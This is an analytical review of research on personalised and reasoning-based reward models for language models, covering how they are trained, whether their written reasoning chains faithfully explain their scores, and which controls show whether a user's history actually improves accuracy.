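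Reinforcement learning also seems to have changed the criteria the model uses. In one example, an author had answered a question about gender discrimination by telling the story of his work as a male secretary. The model trained only by imitation applied the general criteria from its training examples. After reinforcement learning, the model added and prioritised a new criterion, that the argument should be built around a personal story. This single example doesn't show how often new criteria appear or whether they account for the higher accuracy.

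The high scores are only limited evidence for PersRM-R1's approach. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got 94.3% on CCAT without special training. RM-R1, the general-purpose reasoning reward model, got 89.8% with 7 billion parameters, so personal training added about four points over a general model of the same size. The standard test has only 334 pairs across the two collections, from five authors whom the model hadn't seen. Texts by the same person resemble each other, so these pairs provide less evidence than 334 pairs from different people would.

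### Writing style and reading preference

How a person writes can be a poor guide to what they want to read. Suppose the nurse revising for her exam keeps clipped notes full of abbreviations. PersRM-R1 would give a high score to an explanation of sickle-cell disease in the same shorthand, though she may want full sentences because her notes have become hard to follow. Similarly, few people who make spelling mistakes would want an assistant to make them too, and someone who writes long, rambling emails may prefer short answers.

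The two coincide when the assistant writes in the user's name. If it drafts an email for the nurse to send to a colleague, she is likely to want a draft that sounds like her, so authorship is a sensible label. Li and colleagues test their model on this sort of writing, but they describe its scores as measures of personal preference and give conciseness, humour and opinions as examples of what differs between people. They argue that personality shows in a person's writing. That may be true, and someone's vocabulary probably helps to predict whether they will follow a technical answer. But we can't tell from their data how well a person's writing predicts their preferences, because no author said which text they would rather read.

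This also explains why PersRM-R1's accuracy is so much higher than P-GenRM's. A text's author doesn't change, but the people whose choices make up PRISM and Chatbot Arena sometimes contradict themselves, so an accuracy of 94% would be very surprising there. A direct test would be to ask the CCAT or CMCC authors to choose between answers to their own questions, then compare their choices with the model's scores.

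### Pers-GenPRM: a critique for every step

P-GenRM and PersRM-R1 both judge finished responses. Pers-GenPRM, the reward model in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), judges the steps in an assistant's reasoning. It reads a preference the user has stated, the question, and the assistant's reasoning so far. It then writes a critique of the latest step and gives that step a score from −1 to 1.

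The researchers want to catch answers that follow the user's words but miss what the user meant. In one of their examples, a user doesn't want to share their real-time location and asks how to keep their family updated. An assistant might suggest a service that sends a location pin on arrival, which avoids real-time tracking but still creates a record of the user's movements. If the second step in the assistant's reasoning is "the user only objects to live tracking", a critic can give that step a low score with an explanation. A single score for the whole answer wouldn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

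Pers-GenPRM's training data come from DeepPref, a set of 3,000 preference-question pairs in 20 subject areas. A language model plays five experts, including a psychologist, a pragmatist and a contrarian, who each suggest what the user might really want. Further steps branch from these suggestions to form a tree of reasoning chains. A strong language model such as GPT-4.1 then writes a critique and a score for every step, and Pers-GenPRM learns to reproduce them by supervised fine-tuning, much as CoPeR's model learned its chains and ratings.

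The critic never gets a reward for predicting what a user chose, because DeepPref contains no choices by real users. Its scores reflect the evaluating model's assessment of what makes a good inference.

The scoring instructions favour inferences that are not obvious. A logical but fairly obvious inference gets between 0.4 and 0.69, and scores of 0.9 or more are reserved for rare insights. A step that restates the preference or goes straight to a solution gets at most 0.39. These rules suit a user with an unstated motive, but they penalise the right reasoning for a user who means what they say.

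One tree in DeepPref shows how the reasoning can drift from a user's stated preference to needs they never mentioned. The user wants to avoid activities that involve animals, because of allergies in the family, and asks for ideas for a day in the countryside. The first step infers that they value healthy activities that everyone can join, and scores 0.78. The next infers that they like to control their surroundings, and scores 0.87. Later steps add quiet reflection and family bonding. One of the final answers still scores 0.83 even though it recommends birdwatching from designated viewing areas, which is unlikely to set off an allergy but plainly involves animals.

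Li and colleagues score a whole chain by adding up its step scores, which can favour longer chains. Four steps that score 0.8 each total 3.2, while two steps that score 0.95 each total only 1.9.

Some evidence suggests that the critiques and the separate step scores are each useful. The researchers trained assistants with different kinds of reward, then used a language model to judge whether each answer met a deeper need. It judged that 76.3% of answers did when the reward included both critiques and step scores (the full version), compared with 74.7% without step scores and 73.0% without critiques. On 300 test questions, those differences are about five and ten answers. The judge assessed the sort of insight that the critic rewards, so the result doesn't show that users would prefer the full version's answers.

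### Where the training signal comes from

*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kinds of signal in a reward model for images. The model sees images that a user likes and dislikes, writes a profile of their taste in art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation, then scores two new images against it. Xu and colleagues assigned a profile to each of 80,000 simulated users and generated images to fit, so they can reward the model for recovering the true profile. The reward is 0.7 × profile similarity + 0.3 × correct format + 1.0 × correct choice. They measure similarity by comparing the text of the predicted and true profiles, and the images that an image generator produces from each. The trained model chose correctly for 94.5% of these users on average, and for 93.2% when it answered without writing out its reasoning first, so the written reasoning added little after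 training. On image choices by real people, it reached 65.7%, but those labels mostly reflect general quality rather than personal taste.

The four models differ in what they learn from:

| | Chains to imitate | Reward for the reasoning | Reward for the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM | o3, filtered | A judge compares the chain with the user's stated or inferred wishes | The user's recorded choice |
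| PersRM-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B, filtered | None | Which text matches the author |
| Pers-GenPRM | A strong model's critiques and scores | None | None |
| PreferThinker | Claude 3.7, filtered | Similarity to the profile assigned to the user | The simulated user's choice |

Imitation teaches a small model to write a complete chain in the right format, which reinforcement learning can then improve. But it also passes on the teacher's assumptions about what people like, and filtering can make this worse. If o3's chains favour thorough answers for every user, they will tend to pass the filter for users who prefer such answers and fail for users who don't. The remaining examples will then underrepresent unusual tastes, where a personal model is most needed. Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving Claude the correct choice and the true profile before it writes. Fewer unusual cases should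 then drop out, but Claude is explaining an answer it already has, as GPT-4.1-mini did for CoPeR.

A judge's assessment of the chain is more detailed than a right-or-wrong mark. It can reward a good account of the user even when the final choice was wrong, and it can work where nobody recorded a choice. But the judge needs something to compare the chain with. For PRISM, P-GenRM's judge has the user's own words, which come from outside the model. Pers-GenPRM's evaluating model uses its own standard for what makes an inference insightful, and the birdwatching answer shows that this standard can be far from what the user asked for.

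Rewarding the final choice ties training to what the user did, but a chain that guesses the right choice earns the same full reward as one that reaches it by describing the user perfectly. The effect can be measured in PreferThinker because the users' true profiles are known, which is rare. After imitation, the model chose correctly for 81.6% of simulated users who had several tastes and whose profiles hadn't appeared in training, and its predicted profiles were 74.2% accurate. Reinforcement learning without the profile reward raised the share of correct choices to 89.2% but left profile accuracy almost unchanged at 74.1%. When Xu and colleagues added the profile reward, profile accuracy rose to 80.7% and correct choices to 92.8%.

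Nobody can assign a true profile to a real person. P-GenRM's judge uses what people say they want because that is the closest substitute, but the PLUS results on PRISM suggest that people's statements are an imperfect guide to their choices.

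## What a reasoning chain does and does not show about a judgement

A reader will probably take a reasoning chain as the explanation of the score, even if training never checked what it said about the user. That depends on three premises:

1. The chain gives reasons that support the score.
2. Those reasons produced the score.
3. They are the user's own reasons.

If all three hold, a user who disagrees with a score can look for the mistaken sentence and change it.

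### Five properties and how to test them

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Readable | People read the chain without the score and restate its reasons. Their versions should agree. |
| Consistent with its own score | A person or a second model reads the chain with the score removed and predicts the score. |
| Faithful | Someone changes one reason and lets the model finish from there. The score should move the way the new reason implies, and an irrelevant edit should leave it alone. |
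| True of the user | Users give their reasons without seeing the chain. The chain should match them more often than it matches another user's reasons. |
| Correctable | The user edits the chain. The new scores should predict that user's later choices better than the old ones did. |

A chain can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the reward model for the driver who asked about parking rules always prefers the shorter answer, but has learned to write about the user's habits first. It writes, "This user is driving and picked the short answer on four of five earlier drives, so A is better." The chain is easy to follow, it leads to the score, and the driver agrees with it. But it isn't faithful, because the score came from the word count. If the driver parks and changes "is driving" to "has parked" in the chain, the model will still pick the short answer.

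A faithful chain can also be wrong about the user. The model might infer from one impatient message that a user dislikes detail, and then score answers on that basis. This user is worse off than the driver until they see the chain, but editing it will change the scores.

### Do the reasons fit the score?

CoPeR's training chains are useful for checking the first premise because Fu and colleagues measured their quality. They compared the chains with labels already in the data rather than using outside annotators, who they argue would be unreliable because only the seeker knows what the seeker thought.

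GPT-4.1-mini named the supporter's strategy about as accurately on the validation chains (61.0%) as on the training chains (63.4%). Fu and colleagues also checked whether step 3 of the chain, on how well the support matched the seeker's wishes, agreed with the rating. They paired "matched" with four or five stars, "partially matched" with two or three, and "did not match" with one. By this rule, 74.2% of the training chains and 77.2% of the validation chains were consistent.

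These are low figures for a model that had the true rating in its prompt. A model that wrote "matched" in every chain would agree with every rating of four or five stars, which make up 81.5% of the ratings in ESConv. It would score higher than GPT-4.1-mini on consistency, even though its chains would contain no information about any conversation. Some of GPT-4.1-mini's inconsistent chains may reflect its own judgement better than its consistent ones do. If it wrote "partially matched" about a five-star exchange, it may have judged the support on its merits and rated it lower than the seeker did.

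Fu and colleagues print two chains that they consider unacceptable. In one conversation, the seeker was doing well, staying with family for the holidays and going home in January. The supporter said they imagined this could create some stress, and got one star. According to GPT-4.1-mini, the seeker wanted help with academic pressure and anxiety, and the reply "partially matched" this but was too general. Academic pressure isn't mentioned in the printed exchange and probably came from the problem type, which was also in GPT-4.1-mini's prompt.

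In the other conversation, a parent felt bad because they couldn't make their daughter understand that her clothes were inappropriate. The supporter replied that the daughter didn't seem to understand the parent's feelings, and got five stars. GPT-4.1-mini again wrote "partially matched", because the reply recognised the parent's distress but gave no practical advice. It then attributed the five stars to empathy.

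So the same verdict explains both the lowest rating and the highest. If we swapped the endings, both chains would still read well. The reply to the parent might have received one star for its lack of advice, a fault noted just before in step 3, and the reply about the holidays might have received five for mentioning possible stress.

### Why a known rating is easy to explain

Almost any exchange has something to praise and something to criticise, so a model that already has the rating can nearly always find a reason that fits. To tell us anything about the rating, the words must be more likely under one rating than under another. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

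odds of 5 stars against 1, after reading the words = odds before × P(words | 5 stars) / P(words | 1 star)

Suppose GPT-4.1-mini writes "partially matched" for 30% of five-star exchanges and 30% of one-star exchanges. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so a reader who finds the phrase in a chain learns nothing about which of the two ratings the seeker gave. If the model wrote it for 10% of five-star exchanges and 60% of one-star exchanges, finding the phrase would multiply the odds of one star over five by six. We can't tell by reading a plausible explanation which ratio it has.

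The smaller model that learns from the chains has to choose between "matched" and "partially matched" without seeing the rating. If the training chains used these words loosely, the model learns to write a step that hardly narrows down the rating.

One remedy is to keep only explanations that predicted the user's choice, as *SynthesizeMe!* and P-GenRM do. This filter lets many bad explanations through when there are only two options. With free text it is too strict, since a model could write explanations for a very long time before one led to the person's exact reply.

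### Recon: hiding the action and trying to recover it

Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, keep the explanations that a model writes afterwards but add a test. Their task is to predict what a particular person will say next in a conversation. They give the example of someone in a café who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but would suit water better. "I like orange juice" explains the choice of juice. Recon tries to favour the second kind of explanation, in four steps:

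1. A model reads the conversation and the person's actual reply, and writes four candidate explanations. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the reply.
2. A second copy of the model reads the conversation and one explanation, without the reply, and writes what it thinks the person said.
3. A judge model compares this reconstruction with the real reply on style, intent and values.
4. The explanation with the closest reconstruction wins.

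Zhu and colleagues tested whether the winning explanations are useful by attaching them to a person's past replies, retrieving the most relevant replies for a new conversation, and having a model predict the next reply. The baseline used the same past replies, each with a single explanation that was written with the reply in view and never tested. The data came from eight people: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users.

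Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the predictions based on Recon's explanations in 54.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini. The judge was a model that had also helped to select the explanations. With a judge from another company, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 52.1% (95% interval 50.4% to 53.9%). Two people who compared 100 pairs blind preferred Recon's in 60.7% of untied cases, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points. The improvement is probably real and fairly small.

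An explanation could also pass Recon's test by paraphrasing the reply, since a model may not follow the instruction not to reveal it. That can't easily account for the later gains, though, because the past replies were already in the prompt next to their explanations, and repeating them would add nothing to a prediction about a new conversation.

Recon tests one of the five properties, whether a chain is consistent with its own conclusion, and does so more strictly than Fu and colleagues' check. The same test would suit CoPeR. We could give a second model steps 1 to 3 and ask for the rating, leaving out step 4 because it contains the number of stars. From "partially matched", the second model might guess three stars for both the holiday exchange and the one about the daughter, and it would be off by two stars each time.

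Recon can't test whether an explanation is faithful to the person's thinking, because the person had already replied before any model wrote the explanation. Zhu and colleagues point out that a successful reconstruction doesn't establish the person's true reasoning. They do have some evidence that the explanations are specific to a person. For the Supreme Court, they used one justice's past replies and explanations to predict the other's replies. Recon's win rate fell from 61.3% to 49.0%, so its advantage disappeared. We would expect this if the selected explanations captured something about the individual justice, but the wrong justice's past replies may simply have helped too little for any explanation to matter.

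Recon also includes a comparison relevant to models like RM-R1 and PersRM-R1, whose reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer and its format. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to write its reasoning and then the reply, and rewarded it only for how close the reply was to the right one. When they attached this model's reasoning to the past replies, it won 38.4% of comparisons with the untested explanations. Training the model to reach the right reply had apparently produced reasoning that was of little use to another reader.

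They then used the reconstruction score as the reward. The model that writes the explanations trains with GRPO, while the model that reconstructs the reply stays fixed, so the first can increase its reward only by writing explanations that help the second do so. On Prime Minister's Questions, the win rate rose to 70.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters. In one example, the trained model correctly predicted that the prime minister would attack the opposition, whereas the baseline explanation had him defending himself. But with 8 billion parameters the win rate was 50.0%, no better than the baseline, and with 14 billion it was 52.6%.

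### Did the reasons produce the score?

P-GenRM's format would suit an edit test because the model writes out the weight it gives each criterion. In the example about the old car, moving 0.1 of weight from balance to practical detail changed the winner from B to A. If we make that edit in the chain and let the model continue, A should get the higher total. If B still does, the model isn't using the weights written in the chain.

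Passing this test wouldn't show where the weights came from. If a bias towards whichever response came second had shaped them, the chain would accurately show how the weights led to the judgement but leave out the bias. To detect such a bias, we would have to put B first and see whether the weights change.

Changing the number of stars in the last step of CoPeR's reasoning would only show that the model can copy. A better test would change "matched" to "did not match" in step 3, delete step 4, and let the model write the rest. Fu and colleagues didn't try either edit.

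Two earlier experiments give reason to doubt that a reasoning chain shows what determined a judgement. PreferThinker, the reward model for images, chose almost as well without writing out its reasons, though the reasons may still have influenced its choices when it did write them. The reward models that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested mostly made the same predictions after the researchers reversed the preferences in users' histories. If those models had written chains about each user's taste, most of the chains would have described something that had little influence on the choice.

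*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that removes evidence as part of training. Its method, STaRS, predicts how satisfied someone was with an AI overview, the generated summary that some search engines place above their results. The model receives the query, the overview and about four signals from the person's behaviour, such as how long the overview was on screen, which results they clicked and what they searched for next. In its reasoning chain, the model interprets each signal and marks it as positive, negative or neutral, then gives an overall reason and a rating from 1 to 5.

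The interpretation step is necessary because the same behaviour can have opposite meanings. Someone who spends a minute on a page below the overview may have gone there because the overview didn't answer their question, or because it made them curious about something else.

Wang, Shi and colleagues wanted to reward the model for interpreting signals correctly as well as for the final rating, but nobody had labelled the signals. They obtained labels from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2:

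1. DeepSeek writes five chains for each search. Those with the wrong final rating drop out.
2. If more than half of the remaining chains give a signal the same mark, the mark survives.
3. DeepSeek rates the search three times with the signal and three times without it. The mark becomes a training label only if it is positive or negative and the average rating changes by at least one star.

Suppose DeepSeek's ratings average 2.0 stars with all the signals, 3.3 without the follow-up search, and 2.3 without one of the clicks. Removing the follow-up search changes the average by 1.3 stars, so its mark becomes a label. The click is dropped because removing it changes the average by only 0.3.

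Each chain then earns

0.15 × (1 − rating error / 4) + 0.8 × share of labels matched

A chain that marks every labelled signal correctly but misses the rating by two stars scores 0.875, while one that gives the exact rating but marks every signal wrong scores only 0.15. In P-GenRM, by contrast, the process reward can never outweigh the reward for the right choice.

The rewards for the marks also improved the ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.46, and the average error fell from 1.14 to 1.08 stars. When Wang, Shi and colleagues kept the labels but skipped the removal test, the correlation was 0.43, so it helped to concentrate on signals that affected DeepSeek's rating.

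This comes closer to a test of faithfulness than anything in CoPeR, but it tests how DeepSeek uses the evidence, and Qwen3-8B makes the final predictions. Wang, Shi and colleagues didn't remove individual signals from Qwen3-8B's input or edit its chains. The prompt also tells the model not to add up the marks to get the rating, so a reader who sees two positive marks and one negative has no rule for turning them into a rating and can't check whether the model followed one.

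Some evidence suggests that writing the chain affects the result. Without any training, DeepSeek reached a correlation of 0.41 on the search engine data when it interpreted each signal before giving a rating, and 0.36 when it gave the rating directly. Its average error was 1.16 stars with the interpretations and 1.33 without them. The interpretations must have influenced many ratings, but we can't tell from this comparison which ones, or whether the influence came from their content or from the extra text.

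### Are they the user's own reasons?

Users of the search engine could also give reasons for their ratings, so STaRS offers a rare chance to compare chains with users' own reasons. They rated the overview from one to five stars on a form beneath it. Those who gave four or five could then tick reasons such as "Relevant" or "Trustworthy", and the rest could tick complaints such as "Too Verbose". The test set has 1,318 searches, with an average of 1.5 reasons each. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5 match each interpretation in a chain to the closest reason on the form, then compared the results with the reasons users had ticked.

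| | Trained with rewards for the marks | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reason in common | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| Two reasons in common | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Average overlap | 19.1% | 14.5% |

The overlap is the number of reasons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged about 38% (19.1/50.2) where the chain and the user shared at least one reason. We would see this average if users typically ticked one reason and the chain included it along with one or two others.

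In one case, someone searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The full model treated the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was too wordy, and the second search as a good sign because the person seemed to have adopted the recommended two-column layout. The model trained without rewards for the marks treated the viewing time as a sign of thorough content and the new search as a sign that something was missing. The user had marked the overview "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank. Both interpretations are sensible, and without the user's answer there would be no good way to choose between them.

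The 50% match rate is hard to interpret because Wang, Shi and colleagues don't report how often a chain would match by chance. Suppose the form offers satisfied users six reasons and a chain picks two at random. It would match a third of the time if the user ticked one reason, and 60% of the time if the user ticked two. Always naming the most popular reason might match more often. A fair baseline would compare each chain with the reasons ticked by another user who gave the same rating, as the SynthesizeMe researchers did when they compared personas with the wishes of a random participant.

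The rise from 40% to 50% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same users and the same form. Naming more reasons can't explain the rise, because every wrong reason lowers the overlap, and the overlap rose too. But the form gives satisfied users a list of praise to choose from and everyone else a list of complaints. A model that is better at predicting who is satisfied will choose from the right list more often, so some of the ten points may come from predicting ratings better rather than from better understanding why people gave them.

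Even if a chain matched the form perfectly, some doubt about the third premise would remain. Users tick their reasons after giving a rating, from a list someone else wrote, and they can rationalise just as GPT-4.1-mini can. Zhu and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977) for the finding that people's explanations often differ from the processes behind their decisions. Users' stated reasons are still the best available check on a chain, but a match shows only that the user would accept the explanation, not that it is right.

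STaRS also has no user history. It infers reasons from what a user did during one search, so it could detect that the user found this overview too long, but not whether they usually want shorter ones.

### Can the user correct the chain?

None of the CoPeR, STaRS or Recon experiments had a user edit a chain and receive a new score. The closest evidence comes from experiments that replaced a model's guesses about a user with better information, and their results are mixed.

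In Seo and Lee's experiments, judges chose much better with a correct checklist than with a correct persona, so a user who could fix the criteria for a particular question might improve the judgement a great deal. However, those checklists drew on more information than a user would normally supply. The results from PLUS on PRISM are less promising, because participants' own ratings of what they valued helped no more than automatic summaries did.

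The difference may lie in how specific the information is. "I value factuality" rules out few answers, while "compare the two phones feature by feature" is enough to choose between many pairs of answers. If so, users should get more from correcting the criteria for one question than from correcting a general description of themselves. A test would also have to include later questions, because an edit that fixes one verdict could easily make later ones worse.

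### Reward experts that a reader can inspect

A reward model can also be interpretable without writing out its reasoning. If the score is a weighted sum, the weights show exactly how each part contributes, and changing a weight changes the score by a known amount. Editing a reasoning chain, by contrast, may not change the score as expected. Even with a weighted sum, though, the names people give to the parts may be wrong.

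Wang, Mu and colleagues work with a mixture of experts, in which several small reward models, the experts, each score the response. A router reads the prompt and decides how much weight each expert gets:

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

Here π_k(x) is the weight of expert k for prompt x, and the weights add up to 1. In a standard mixture, the router spreads the weight almost evenly over the near-identical experts. To make the experts differ, Wang, Mu and colleagues add three terms to the training objective. The first penalises spreading the weight for a single prompt over many experts. The second encourages equal use of the experts over a whole batch, so that no single expert gets all the weight. The third penalises similarity between the experts' estimates of how much better one response is than another.

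They tested this on Reddit questions in four broad categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model had five experts and was not given the categories. Of the 50 test questions on which each expert received the most weight, 84.8% belonged to that expert's main category, compared with 60.8% for the standard mixture. The router put 98.9% of the weight on the professional expert for a question about neighbours who kept calling the police. For a question about why Norse paganism faded away if Thor was really present in the Marvel comics, it put 82.2% on fiction and most of the rest on an academic expert.

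Pairwise accuracy was 70.2%, against 72.9% for the standard mixture and 70.7% for an ordinary reward model with a single score. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the router, which often failed to give the best expert the most weight on academic and professional questions. On a much larger dataset, the drop was only about one point.

Researchers ran an edit test to check whether an expert does what its label implies. They trained a model with ten experts on pairs whose preferred response depends on a stated attribute, such as clarity or creativity. For each attribute, they found the expert that the router used most, then removed the attribute from the prompt and raised that expert's weight by hand. With all the weight on the chosen expert, the model correctly judged more than 60% of the pairs it had got wrong without that expert. Raising the weight of a random expert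 also changed many verdicts, so the effect comes partly from differences between the experts and only partly from the accuracy of the labels.

The experts' labels mostly describe the question. On the larger dataset, a language model wrote them by summarising the prompts that each expert handled, for example "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". The correlation between an expert's weight and whether a prompt fitted its description averaged 0.38, the highest of the methods tested but far from perfect. A user who learns that the mathematics expert scored an answer still doesn't know whether that expert gives higher scores to short proofs or long ones. The router's only input is the prompt, so two users with the same question get the same weights until someone adapts the model.

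Adapting the model takes examples rather than an edited sentence. Wang, Mu and colleagues kept the experts fixed and adjusted the router on 50 choices that followed one attribute. Average accuracy over seven attributes rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the standard mixture gained 9.6 points and reached 53.5%. Five examples were enough to gain 14 points. Accuracy started below 50% because the dataset contains many pairs where the attribute reverses the usual preference. For humour, it rose from 29.8% to 80.6%. Each of these tests used a preference for a single named quality, which is simpler than a person's taste. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, who blend several preferences, the gain was 2.5 points, and the standard mixture lost 0.7.

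### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues introduced, shows how much of a user's score is personal. It splits each user's weights in two:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is how user u's weights differ from them. As before, e is the embedding and V holds the base rewards. Setting δ_u to zero gives every user the shared score, so the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal part contributes.

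Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19, on 200 people from Community Alignment with a median of 225 choices each. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their penalty on large personal weights had suppressed a real effect. Without the penalty, the change was −0.12 points, with a spread of 0.24. Limiting the analysis to people with at least 200 or 250 choices made no difference either. These users' personal weights would therefore not help predict their choices, even if a system showed the weights with complete accuracy.

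The shared part did predict choices, so Eldagla and colleagues tried to identify which qualities it rewards. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differ in one quality, such as confidence or formatting. The average difference between the paired responses' embeddings gives a direction for that quality. The cosine between this direction and the shared reward is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Seven of the eleven qualities lined up with the shared reward better than random directions do, but the cosines were only about 0.03 to 0.08.

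The directions changed when a second language model wrote the pairs for six of the qualities from the same instructions. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.67, but it was 0.95 for creativity and −0.25 for repetition. Random variation in the text doesn't explain this, since directions from two halves of the same model's pairs had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. Both models' examples of repetition also looked correct to the researchers. The same reward model could thus appear to favour repetition or penalise it, depending on which language model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers report which model they used, or average the directions from several.

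## Whether the user's history changes the score for the better

When Eldagla and colleagues removed the personal part of their reward model, it predicted people's choices about as well as before. So a personalised model's accuracy may not come from the user's history. If a model picks a nurse's preferred answer 70% of the time, we also need to know how often it does so without her past choices.

### Three controls

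The simplest control is to remove the history and measure whether accuracy falls. If it does, the history was probably helping, although a model trained with a history in every example may also do badly without one just because the input differs from its training data.

Swapping in another user's history preserves the input's format, but a different person usually asks about different subjects. If a nurse's model receives the past choices of someone who only asks about cars, its accuracy may fall because those choices are irrelevant to the nurse's questions, even if the two people have the same tastes.

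A pooled model trained on the same data learns to score responses without the user's history, so comparing it with the personalised model shows how much personalising helps in practice. The comparison is fair only if the two models are otherwise alike.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. Its model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six other articles from the same user. The task isn't reward modelling, but the controls work the same way. The last column gives the advantage of the user's own history in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

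| History supplied | Accuracy | Advantage of own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in wording | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

A user's own history appears to improve accuracy over four times as much when compared with a random user's history as when compared with a model trained without histories. Most of the larger gain reflects harm from the wrong history, which left the model 7.9 points less accurate than the one trained without histories.

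Much of the effect also came from the subject matter. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the categories of the six articles, not their text, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 86% as large. Showing the same model the user's own history instead of hiding it raised the score by 9.7 points when the new article's category appeared among the six, and lowered it by 0.7 when it didn't.

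*APeB* (2026) uses a similar swap to test AI shopping agents. Across 500 shopping sessions, it compares the user's real history with no history and with a different user's history of the same length, and concludes that having the right user's history matters. The two users' histories may still contain different products, though what someone usually buys is part of their taste in shopping. For a reward model, a better swap would use the history of someone who asks similar questions but prefers different answers.

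### How much a pooled model already predicts

Zhang and colleagues compared their model, P-GenRM, with a pooled model and with earlier personalised methods on the two parts of PersonalRewardBench. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over five runs. All the models are 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no history | 56.4 ± 2.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
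| GPO | 57.9 ± 2.2 | 57.3 ± 1.1 |
| VPL | 58.1 ± 2.6 | 58.3 ± 0.7 |
| PAL | 57.3 ± 2.5 | 56.7 ± 1.2 |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 0.6 |
| Pooled model fine-tuned with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 62.8 ± 0.9 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 65.3 ± 0.6 |

On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM scores 22.7 points above guessing. The pooled model, which doesn't know who the user is, scores 17.2 points above guessing, or 76% of P-GenRM's gain. On PRISM, the pooled model gains 13.3 points to P-GenRM's 15.3, or 87% as much. The remaining 24% and 13% reflect everything P-GenRM adds, including its reasoning chains and reinforcement learning as well as the user's history.

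P-GenRM beats the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and about 2 on PRISM. If the runs are independent, these leads are about 2.0 and 2.5 times their standard errors, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain. All five runs also use the same users, only 89 of them on Chatbot Arena, so another group might give a different result.

GPO, VPL and PAL all did worse than the pooled model, by 9 to 10 points on Chatbot Arena and 5 to 7 on PRISM. The pooled model probably had much more training data, so the gap doesn't show that user vectors are harmful. Because the pooled model needs no history, it can learn from people who made only one or two choices. In the original SynthesizeMe experiments, the unfiltered training data had 23,025 entries from Chatbot Arena, of which only 4,169 came from users with enough data for a persona. For PRISM, the figures were 43,532 and 25,878.

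Adding SynthesizeMe prompts to the pooled model gives a fairer comparison, because the type of model and most of the training data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts raised the score by 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.4 on PRISM. In the original experiments, a model of the same size gained 1.4 points and lost 1.6, respectively. These differences are all within or close to the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that a persona and examples improve a well-trained pooled model.

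P-GenRM's accuracy does seem to depend on whose history it uses. The system can also score a response using the past choices of other users with similar inferred preferences. With eight such scores and none from the user's own history, accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. With eight scores from the user's own history, it was 73.6% and 65.8%. These gaps of 6.7 and 8.1 points are better evidence than a random swap would provide, because the other users were chosen for their similar preferences. But the 57.7% on PRISM was also well below the pooled model's 63.3%. As in the news experiment, someone else's history may be worse than none, so the gaps probably overstate what the user's own history adds.

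### Personalized RewardBench

Nobody knows exactly why the users in Chatbot Arena and PRISM chose the responses they did. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of responses for which the reason for the preference is known. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. People who post there often explain what they need, and a language model had turned each explanation into about five criteria, which human annotators checked.

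For each of 2,830 questions, each from a different user, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The first answer counts as the user's choice. The user's profile consists of up to ten earlier posts, selected for their relevance to the question.

Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a final checker had the faulty ones rewritten. Across the three subject areas, the chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the personal criteria, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. On accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, the chosen answers averaged 4.89 to 4.99 and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.72. Ma and colleagues consider the general quality equivalent, but the rejected answers scored slightly lower on every measure, which could help a judge pick the chosen answer without knowing anything about the user.

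Style also helped distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Simple classifiers that used only function words, or only features such as sentence length and punctuation, could tell them apart 61–65% of the time. But the reward models probably didn't rely much on exact wording, because paraphrasing every answer changed their accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

Without the profile, the most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash, with 72.4% to 75.9% in the three areas. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation, but a judge without information about the user cannot personalise its choice. Its score mostly reflects how far the personal criteria overlap with what anyone would want. For example, one user needed advice on talking to a supervisor, and an answer that covered this would look better to most readers.

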